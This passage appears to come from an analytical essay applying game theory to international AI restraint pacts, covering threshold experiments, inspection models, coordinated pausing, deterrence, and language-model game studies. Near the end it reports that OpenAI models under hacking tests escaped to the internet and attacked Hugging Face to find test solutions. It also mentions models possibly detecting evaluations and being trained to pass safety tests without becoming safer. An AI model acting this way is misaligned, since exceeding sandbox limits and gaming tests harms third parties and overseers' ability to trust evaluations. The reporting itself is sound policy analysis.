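Refunds serve the same purpose when players contribute money. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) imagine neighbours who can each offer any sum towards a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its price and returns the money if they don't. Everyone offering nothing is still a Nash equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a neighbour loses nothing if the offers fall short. Anyone who sees even a slight chance that the others will offer something therefore has reason to offer too. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, as well as equilibria that small mistakes would upset. In every remaining equilibrium, the neighbours get the light if its combined value to them exceeds its price.

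The proof assumes that every neighbour knows what the light is worth to the others. Without that knowledge, they may offer too little and gamble that the others will make up the difference. The proof also covers only one light. If the neighbours could buy several, a single round of offers would not guarantee the efficient number, so Bagnoli and Lipman use a sequence of rounds. An AI pact would have both complications, because developers don't know how much their rivals fear a catastrophe and must agree on how strict the limits should be.

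When Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, tested the mechanism on players who knew one another's incomes and valuations, the results supported the prediction. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, compared groups with and without a refund. Ten Canadian students had ten tokens each per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. If the pot reached a target, every student received a reward. If it fell short, contributors got their tokens back in some sessions and lost them in others. The table gives the average pot in the last five of 25 rounds, with two figures where two groups played the same game:

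| Target | Reward to each player | Pot without refund | Pot with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 0.3 and 0.0 | 49.2 |
| 50 | 30 | 5.7 and 50.9 | 50.3 |
| 75 | 10 | 2.2 | 73.8 and 65.9 |
| 75 | 32.5 | 3.6 | 75.7 |

The refund helped most when the target was high, because contributors then had more to lose without it. At a target of 25 it made no significant difference. But when the reward was small, the refund kept total contributions close to the target but below it. The two groups with a target of 75 and a reward of 10 did not reach 75 once in the last five rounds. Cadsby and Maynes explain that a refund removes the fear that would otherwise lead players to pay nothing, but doesn't stop them from trying to get away with paying less. Conditional pledges on AI could similarly keep a pact in negotiation for years, always slightly short of the participation it needs.

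Later results narrow the finding. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, found that a refund increases efficiency only when players' endowments are small relative to the target and contributions in many groups would otherwise fall towards zero. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, tested a one-shot game. Coordination often failed, and imposing a threshold was useless at best and often harmful, across a range of refund rates. Negotiators who can revise their offers over many meetings are in a better position than players who choose only once.

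### A bonus for signing

Under Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if too few people sign for the contract to succeed. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a public good that costs each contributor $80 and is worth $100 to each. A person who signs gains $20 if the contract succeeds and receives the bonus if it fails. If the contract requires everyone's signature, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. If it requires fewer, some people can again free-ride, but the expectation of failure is no longer self-fulfilling, because anyone who expects the contract to fail has a reason to sign and collect the bonus.

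The result is weaker when the organiser does not know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. An organiser who maximises profit then asks about half of a large group to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. He invented the mechanism he is evaluating, and his examples are mostly dikes and bridges. A sponsor of an AI pact would have to promise to give every signatory something developers value, such as money or chips, if the pact failed. Few governments would promise a rival chips if talks collapsed.

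### Joining and complying

A collector can hold money until the target is reached, but developers can't hand over their restraint in advance. They have to keep holding back after a pact takes effect, and one that secretly races gets T while the others get S.

According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a treaty has to provide incentives to join with a serious commitment, to stay in, and to comply. A conditional pledge provides only the first of these.

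Matching increases the reward for each extra unit of restraint. In Barrett's example, where the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, giving one unit costs a player 1 and saves that player 0.3, so nobody gives. If the nine other players have promised to match every unit, a player who gives one more unit raises the total by ten and saves 3. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that such promises could in theory increase emission cuts and welfare without extensive monitoring. States would still have to keep their promise to match, and a breach would probably be harder to detect in a training run than in national emissions.

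### Talk between unequal players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, tested non-binding pledges in Milinski and colleagues' game. Six students started with €40 each and had a group target of €120, with a 50 per cent risk of loss if they missed it. The experimenters fixed contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every student paid €6 in total over those rounds. In unequal groups, three students paid €12 each and three paid nothing, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" players with €40. In half the groups, players twice announced how much they intended to give.

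| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups that reached the target | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups that reached the target | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges helped most where players were unequal, but each condition had only ten groups, so chance could explain much of the difference. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players tended to pay more, which reduced the inequality during the game.

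The payoffs may explain why agreement is harder in unequal groups. After the third round the group still needed €84. If everyone paid €14, a rich player would keep €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody paid anything more. A poor player would keep €14, the same as its average if nobody paid more. If the rich paid €20 each and the poor €8, everyone would finish with €20, but the rich would gain nothing on average. Equal payments and equal outcomes each leave half the group with no reason to agree, and only a split between the two benefits everyone.

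AI developers could have the same dispute. An equal pause preserves the leader's advantage, which a laggard may see as unfair, while a pause that lets the laggard catch up takes away what the leader has gained.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another collective-risk experiment, in which communication helped cooperative players persist when their group fell behind but had no effect on genuine free riders.

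### Trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship* likewise attributes the protocol's success partly to the threat of trade restrictions against non-members.

Suppose that eleven countries trade with one another, that each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side, and that a country's own restraint under the treaty leaves it worse off by 4. Without trade restrictions, every country stays out. If members stop trading with non-members, a country that joins loses its trade with outsiders, and one that stays out loses its trade with members. Joining is then worthwhile once eight of the other ten have joined. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria,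 as in a stag hunt, so the restrictions must come with a way to get the first eight to join, such as an entry-into-force clause.

The penalty must be large enough to bring T below R. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 4, it must be more than 1. A penalty of 2 turns the game into the stag hunt with a tipping belief of 2/3, in which players must still trust one another.

Treaty members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty served members' own interests, because production could otherwise have moved to those countries. For AI, the obvious equivalent is denying access to advanced chips and cloud computing. But a state already cut off by export controls has little more to lose by refusing to sign. Offering to restore its access would be a stronger incentive, and would raise R instead of lowering T. Restored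 access would also give that state the means to race if the agreement later broke down.

### Whether a cheat could win

Inspection lowers T by giving a cheater less time to build a lead before its rival responds. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how good the inspection has to be in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These guarantees would come from a processor in a tamper-resistant case alongside each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block computations that an agreement forbade.

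Their model has two states that are already in an agreement. If one cheats and the other finds out, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, so R = 1. Write v for the value of winning the race, d for the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w for the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0. The payoff from cheating is then

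T = v × (1 − d) × w,

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1, which means that

w < 1/(v × (1 − d)).

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for v. A state that cared only about keeping what it has would put v near 1, and one that valued every gain in territory and resources equally could put it anywhere from 2 to 10. They set d at 0.1, partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than that. With these values the limit is 1/1.35, so a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 74 per cent.

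The limit depends heavily on the value of winning:

| Value of winning (v) | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 1/3 | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% | 67% |

A figure of 100 per cent means that even certain victory would not justify cheating. Figures below 50 per cent mean that no inspection could keep the agreement in place, because a state that cheated would have about an even chance of winning even if its rival noticed at once. In those cases both states would rather race than comply with it.

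Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that the agreement is stable, however likely a cheat is to win, when the risk of catastrophe, d, exceeds 1 − 1/v, where v is the value of winning. They write 1/v instead. If winning is worth 4, the risk has to exceed 75 per cent, not 25.

An agreement can meet the condition and still fail for lack of trust. Suppose both states might cheat at the same time and would then be equally likely to win, so that P is 0.675 when v = 1.5 and d = 0.1. The tipping belief is about 42 per cent if the first to cheat wins 60 per cent of the time, but 83 per cent if it wins 70 per cent of the time. Holding back is risk-dominant only if the first to cheat has less than about a 62 per cent chance of winning, so inspectors have to work faster than the limit of 74 per cent implies.

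Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than to a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would carry less risk, and the limit would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent.

The same calculation shows when a leading state would refuse to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth only 1. The lagging state could offer concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08.

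The chips could enforce an agreement by reporting violations or by blocking forbidden work. If they only report violations, each state keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, and a breach could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. Blocking makes cheating harder, but a state that finds a flaw in the system can race while its rival remains restricted, which raises w. Chips made without the processor are another gap, so inspectors would have to watch factories and track existing stocks. Random checks can help, since inspectors who examine one chip in every thousand in detail have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised chips.

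### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more after a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

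This history shows how long a state can cheat when nobody has the right to inspect it, but it is weaker evidence about the consequences of cheating on an AI agreement. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it evidently found unilateral restraint acceptable. The secret Soviet weapons did not give Moscow a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, w may have mattered little because v was small. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance has a much stronger reason to cheat, and its rivals have more to lose if they discover the cheating only years later.

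### Pausing when a model fails a test

Developers could also agree in advance on an event that triggers a pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a five-step scheme. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the problem and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety standard.

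The scheme gives a developer a reason to report a dangerous capability. A developer that finds one and pauses alone gets S. If it keeps quiet and everyone carries on, it gets P, and if its report leads its rivals to pause too, it gets R. This works only if the rivals do pause, and Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements with increasing power to make them do so: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and a law. They consider a shared auditor particularly promising in the near term and think governments should eventually make pauses compulsory.

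Competition law is one of the main obstacles to pledges between companies. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade in the United States. A joint promise to stop developing products could violate both, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make separate commitments without discussing them, or have an auditor tell the others about a failed test. They also advise companies not to retaliate against those that refuse to take part. Following that advice would remove the penalty that lowers T, so a private pact has to rely on fear of bad publicity unless a government grants an exemption or imposes penalties itself.

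A contract can include fines, but a company that expects to earn more by racing can pay the fine and continue. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. A leading company could trigger a pause just to delay its competitors, and a lagging one could do so to catch up. If companies keep improving their methods during a pause on training large models, capabilities could jump when it ends. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect.

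### Threats against a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence can restrain states without an agreement. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would, they argue, sabotage the project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fear of this response would keep every state from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already in it.

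The threat of sabotage lowers T without requiring trust. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 4, suppose that successful sabotage leaves the racing state with 0. Racing alone is then worth less than joint restraint if sabotage has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. The state that holds back is also less exposed, because it can stop its rival instead of accepting S.

Sabotage may start a war. Suppose that sabotage returns both states to P = 2 unless it leads to war, which is worth −50 to each. If being left behind is worth 0, a state gains from carrying out its threat only if the chance of war is below about 4 per cent. A rival that thinks war is more likely than that can ignore the threat. If being left behind is worth −20, the state would accept a chance of war of up to about 42 per cent. The more a state fears being left behind, the more credible its threat becomes and the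 greater the risk of war it will accept.

To keep such a balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let other states see into them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further objection that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Security that protects a model from theft could therefore make deterrence less stable. States would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, since AI progress is gradual and has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch.

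### Players that stay outside

A player that truly prefers racing alone can sign any of these agreements to slow the others down. If it values victory at 5 times the agreement and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, inspection would have to keep its chance of winning by cheating below 22 per cent to deter it. Even if the others discovered the cheating immediately, that chance would still be about 50 per cent. If cheating gave it a 60 per cent chance of winning, a penalty would have to exceed 1.7 times the value of the agreement to deter it. The others might be able to stop it by sabotage, but they would risk war.

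Non-signatories that catch up are a problem even if every signatory keeps its word. An outsider that is 12 months behind and continues at full speed catches up in 12 months if the signatories stop, and in 24 months if they continue at half speed. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that concern about China catching up was overblown, because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason looks weaker now that Chinese labs follow closely behind American ones.

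Signatories to a pause could agree to resume AI development whenever an outsider came close to catching up. That would limit how far they could fall behind, but the pact would last only as long as their lead, and each signatory would have reason to prepare for the restart. To make the pact last longer, they would have to persuade the outsider to join, but the outsider would gain more by refusing the longer they held back.

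## Experiments with simulated AI races and with AI systems as players

The players in the laboratory games described so far were mostly students dividing small sums of money. Some researchers have asked people to play the roles of governments and AI companies. Others have had language models play the games, or told human players that AI was involved.

### Playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams: two states, such as the United States and China, and two companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, every team chose policies and research projects without knowing what the others were choosing, and could keep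 some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

A team that built the most advanced kind of AI in the game rolled dice to determine whether the system was safe. Several teams often built one in the final turn, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending, so the rules made loss of control a weakest-link problem.

Companies generally began to race one another, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. In most games, states backed their own companies. Cooperation usually came only after a government nationalised companies or formed a partnership with them. That leaves fewer players who have to trust one another, which also helps cooperation in the threshold models.

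Many races led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the two states usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they signed a hurried agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

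The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The threat of such attacks often failed to deter racing in these games, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to deter states.

These patterns are weak evidence about how often real rivals would cooperate. The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory. They also built some of the results into the rules. The designers intended companies to outrun governments unless governments act early, and each team has its own victory conditions, which give it a reason to race that a real company might not share.

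The players were better informed than most people, and in at least 39 games some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But the organisers recruited largely by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and they held no in-person games in China, so the Chinese leaders in these games probably mostly reflect how Western players imagine them. The players also had no real company or country to lose if they played badly.

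Role-play is more useful for finding out what could break an agreement, such as secret research, a change of president or a rival that is about to lose. It also made the facilitators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement secured the autonomy of Western states. In RAND's model, such a guarantee raises the payoff for coming second and so reduces what a country gains by racing alone.

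### Language models in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Researchers can have language models play thousands of games at little cost, then change one sentence of the instructions and run the games again. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios by turning AI risks from a catalogue compiled at MIT into short stories with the structure of six standard games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision.

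Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often it chose what was best for both players together, which in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma means holding back:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
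| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Across all six games the rate was 61 per cent. The averages for the first two games follow the order theory suggests. However, five of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that looks cooperative in one game may not be cooperative in another.

Cobben and colleagues count racing in a stag hunt as a failure, although racing can be sensible for a player who doubts that its partner will cooperate. The 57 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often models reason badly.

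The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers presented the game. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, models made the socially best choice in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken about 11 percentage points less often on average. When they removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, models raced 91 per cent of the time. This may be because models learn from text that includes textbooks in which racing is the correct answer to a prisoner's dilemma.

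Models may recognise the game even when it is presented as a story. Two people who read 30 of the scenarios without seeing the payoffs agreed on the type of game in 26 of them, so a model could probably identify it too. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten of the players for signs that a player had noticed it was being tested and changed its behaviour. It found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This check misses anything a model leaves out of its written reasoning, and a model can recognise a stag hunt without suspecting a test.

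Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories and tested six models on them. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of socially best choices by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts increased the share of games in which both sides raced from 6 per cent to 38 per cent, and messages increased it to 26 per cent. This happened because models that learned the other side would give way often went ahead themselves, which is the self-interested response in chicken. Two AI developers who could each prevent a disaster alone would have the same problem with each other's promises.

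These rates are weak evidence of what a president or a chief executive would do, because no model had anything to lose and the wording of the scenario changed the answer. They are more relevant to governments and companies that let language models advise or negotiate for them. Two sides using different models might cooperate less, since the rate fell by 6 points on average when different models played each other. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its choices, so stronger models will not necessarily do better.

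### Whether language models respond to the size of the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues had run with students, with units in place of euros. Across 3,950 games, Huynh and colleagues varied the instructions, the other players and the risk, which ranged from zero to certainty.

The students had succeeded more often when the risk was higher, but most of the models contributed about the same at every positive risk. The table gives the average number of units, out of 40, that each player contributed. An equal share of the target is 20:

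| Model | Original instructions, no risk | Original instructions, 10% and 90% risk combined | Told that only its own payoff matters, no risk | The same, 10% risk | The same, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
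| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk and a contribution helped nobody. At a risk of 10 per cent, contributing is not worthwhile on average, and the students who gave up on the target did better than the models that reached it. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, and it did so only after being instructed that only its own payoff mattered.

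The original instructions named the game and said that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues removed that wording in one version and the hints at an equal split in another, and most models still contributed at least their share. The game's name therefore does not explain the contributions, though models may still recognise Milinski and colleagues' experiment from its rules.

When Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna which strategy had the higher payoff, the models mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed. A government that tested an AI adviser by asking it about the dangers of racing therefore could not be sure that the same system would act on those dangers as a negotiator.

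The models responded to one another. Three contributed less when their partners were generous, and they stopped or nearly stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups made up only of Qwen3-235B reached the target in just 2 per cent of games. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always succeeded, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that had paid more than their share could still reach the target without the missing payment. Similarly, a single late breach could undo a pact among AI developers that only just avoids danger when everyone complies.

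The people who deploy AI agents may also favour the ones that earn most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by letting successful models replace less successful ones. When the whole population was a single group of six, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, because the member who contributes least to a group always earns more than the average of the others. At a risk of 90 per cent, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 whose members met in changing groups, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. The few leading AI developers are more like the single group, because they measure themselves mainly against one another.

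Language models' play in simple games predicts some of their behaviour elsewhere. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 models play six games and then work in teams that analysed data on a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in a weakest-link game produced more accurate reports, even after controlling for general ability. But the teams had a common goal, and no member stood to gain from another's delay. In the weakest-link game itself, the models came close to the best joint outcome 64 per cent of the time, whereas human groups of that size usually end up making little effort. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for people in the game that most resembles a many-player stag hunt.

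### When others may be using AI

AI can also change how people treat one another. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Everyone played each of two games once, in groups of four. The study mainly compared about 80 people in groups where nobody could use AI with about 80 who could not use it themselves but knew that others in their group might.

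In the first game, a player could put up to 20 tokens into a common pot, and each token returned 0.4 to every member of the group. Contributing is best for the group, but a selfish player gives nothing. The second was a weakest-link game in which each player committed up to 20 hours to a project. Each hour reduced that player's payoff by 1, and everyone received 1.6 times the lowest number of hours anyone chose.

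| | Nobody can use AI | Others may use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.5 | 7.4 | −22% |
| Hours committed | 12.6 | 10.4 | −18% |
| Hours expected from others | 11.4 | 9.4 | −17% |

Contributions and hours each fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Both results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, so another experiment might find smaller effects or none. Atella-Suri and Kube had also predicted the opposite result for the weakest-link game, because they thought people would expect AI advice to steer others towards the outcome best for everyone.

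The likely explanation is that people lost confidence in one another. In both conditions, about 85 per cent were willing to commit more hours if the others did, but the effort they expected from the others fell. This corresponds to a lower p in a stag hunt with unchanged payoffs. High effort already requires a lot of confidence in this game. A player choosing between 20 hours and none should expect to do better with 20 only if there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that all three others also choose 20, or about 85 per cent confidence in each of them.

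The players had some reason for doubt. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the weakest-link game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended 20 hours 95 times. Two governments that consulted different models could get opposite advice about the same agreement.

The participants were strangers who met once and could not talk. Negotiators who knew each other, or who agreed to consult the same system, might lose less confidence. The experiment varied only whether others might use AI, so it cannot show what happens when people see the advice the other side received.

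### AI that persuades people to contribute or to hold out

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested AI advisers that took a side. They recruited 1,283 people for 307 games, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, each player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give. If the group gave less than 6 tokens per player on average, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone lost what they had kept in that round.

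In some groups, players made a provisional choice, talked to an AI system for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The system argued for giving either more or less, and in half of these groups it tailored its arguments to each player's answers in a personality test.

| Adviser | Average contribution | Rounds out of 5 in which the group met the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
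| Fixed written message in favour of giving | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI in favour of giving | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| The same, tailored to the player | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI against giving | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| The same, tailored to the player | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The tailored selfish adviser reduced contributions by only 14 per cent, but the number of successful rounds fell by almost half. Groups without an adviser gave just over the required 6 tokens, so a small cut often took them below that threshold. Players who received this advice also earned less on average than those without an adviser, because everyone in their group received the same advice.

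The benefit of the cooperative advisers faded after the first few rounds, whereas the harm done by the selfish ones lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their design may exaggerate the difference. The selfish advisers usually suggested cutting a contribution by 2 or 3 tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding about 1. The cooperative advisers also had less room to help, because the groups without an adviser already met the target three times out of four.

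A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty has months and a large staff, so a half-minute conversation would hardly sway it as much. But the outcome would still be sensitive to small changes near the threshold. If a pact needs five developers and has exactly five, anyone who wants it to fail has to persuade only one to leave.

### Leaving the decision to a machine

Players can also delegate their decisions to artificial agents. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with a collective-risk game in which groups of only artificial agents succeeded more often than groups of people. Groups of three people and three agents did no better than groups of people, although the agents had been successful in earlier games. The people in these mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they were leaving more of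 the contributing to the agents.

Terrucha and colleagues explain this with a model in which people copy whoever does better, while the agents follow a fixed rule. Whether reliable agents make people more or less cooperative depends on how many contributors the group needs. Suppose that a group has six members, that contributing costs a tenth of a player's wealth and that failure brings a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. If five of the six must contribute, then under the pivotal-player condition a player has reason to contribute only if they think each of the others is at least 45 per cent likely to do so. If three of the six are agents that always contribute, the group needs only two of the three people, and the figure falls to about 6 per cent. But if the group needs only three contributors, the agents are enough, and no person has a reason to contribute.

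Developers could make a similar choice by building systems that automatically stop a training run when a model fails a safety test. If almost every developer has to hold back, a few automatic pauses would make it much easier for the others to join, but if only a few have to, the others would race. The game-theoretic model assumes that agents lose nothing by contributing, whereas a company that installed an automatic pause would lose something each time it was triggered, and its rivals could plan for the pauses.

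## Attempts at joint restraint by AI developers and governments, 2023 to 2026

Students and language models lose little when cooperation fails in an experiment, but AI companies and governments have faced the real choice between racing and holding back since at least 2023. Their actions are evidence of how they rank the outcomes and what they expect of one another. As with Kydd's costly signals, the most informative actions are those that rivals can see and that require the actor to give something up.

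### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading developer stopped. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. Four months after the letter, Musk announced xAI, a new competitor to OpenAI.

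According to TIME, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any action. The heads of the three leading laboratories were thus willing to acknowledge the danger in public but not to stop training because of it.

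The lack of a joint pause in 2023 could have been a stag hunt that failed for want of trust, but only if a pause would have been worth having. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the idea "made little sense" then because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so in Amodei's view, studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, joint restraint was worth no more to developers than joint racing, and more trust would not have produced a pause. His account is weak evidence of what he believed in 2023, since he wrote it three years later and his own company would have had to stop. It is still a reason not to treat 2023 as proof that developers cannot coordinate.

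### Policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A new clause allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more careful than the other developer.

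The last condition matters most. Two companies that both followed such a clause could not undercut each other step by step, as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because neither could go below the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the field. The clause makes safeguards depend on the weakest link, even for dangers that most companies' care would still reduce.

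In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models, and made a pause depend partly on its competitors. A company afraid of holding back alone would do this, but so would one that preferred to race, so the change does not reveal which game Anthropic thinks it is in. It does show that rivals could not have relied much on the original promise, because Anthropic was free to rewrite it.

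### The July statement and the August pauses

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test.

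The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development, in case the world needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement eventually drew 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but said the need for pacing would arise "at some point in the future", as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

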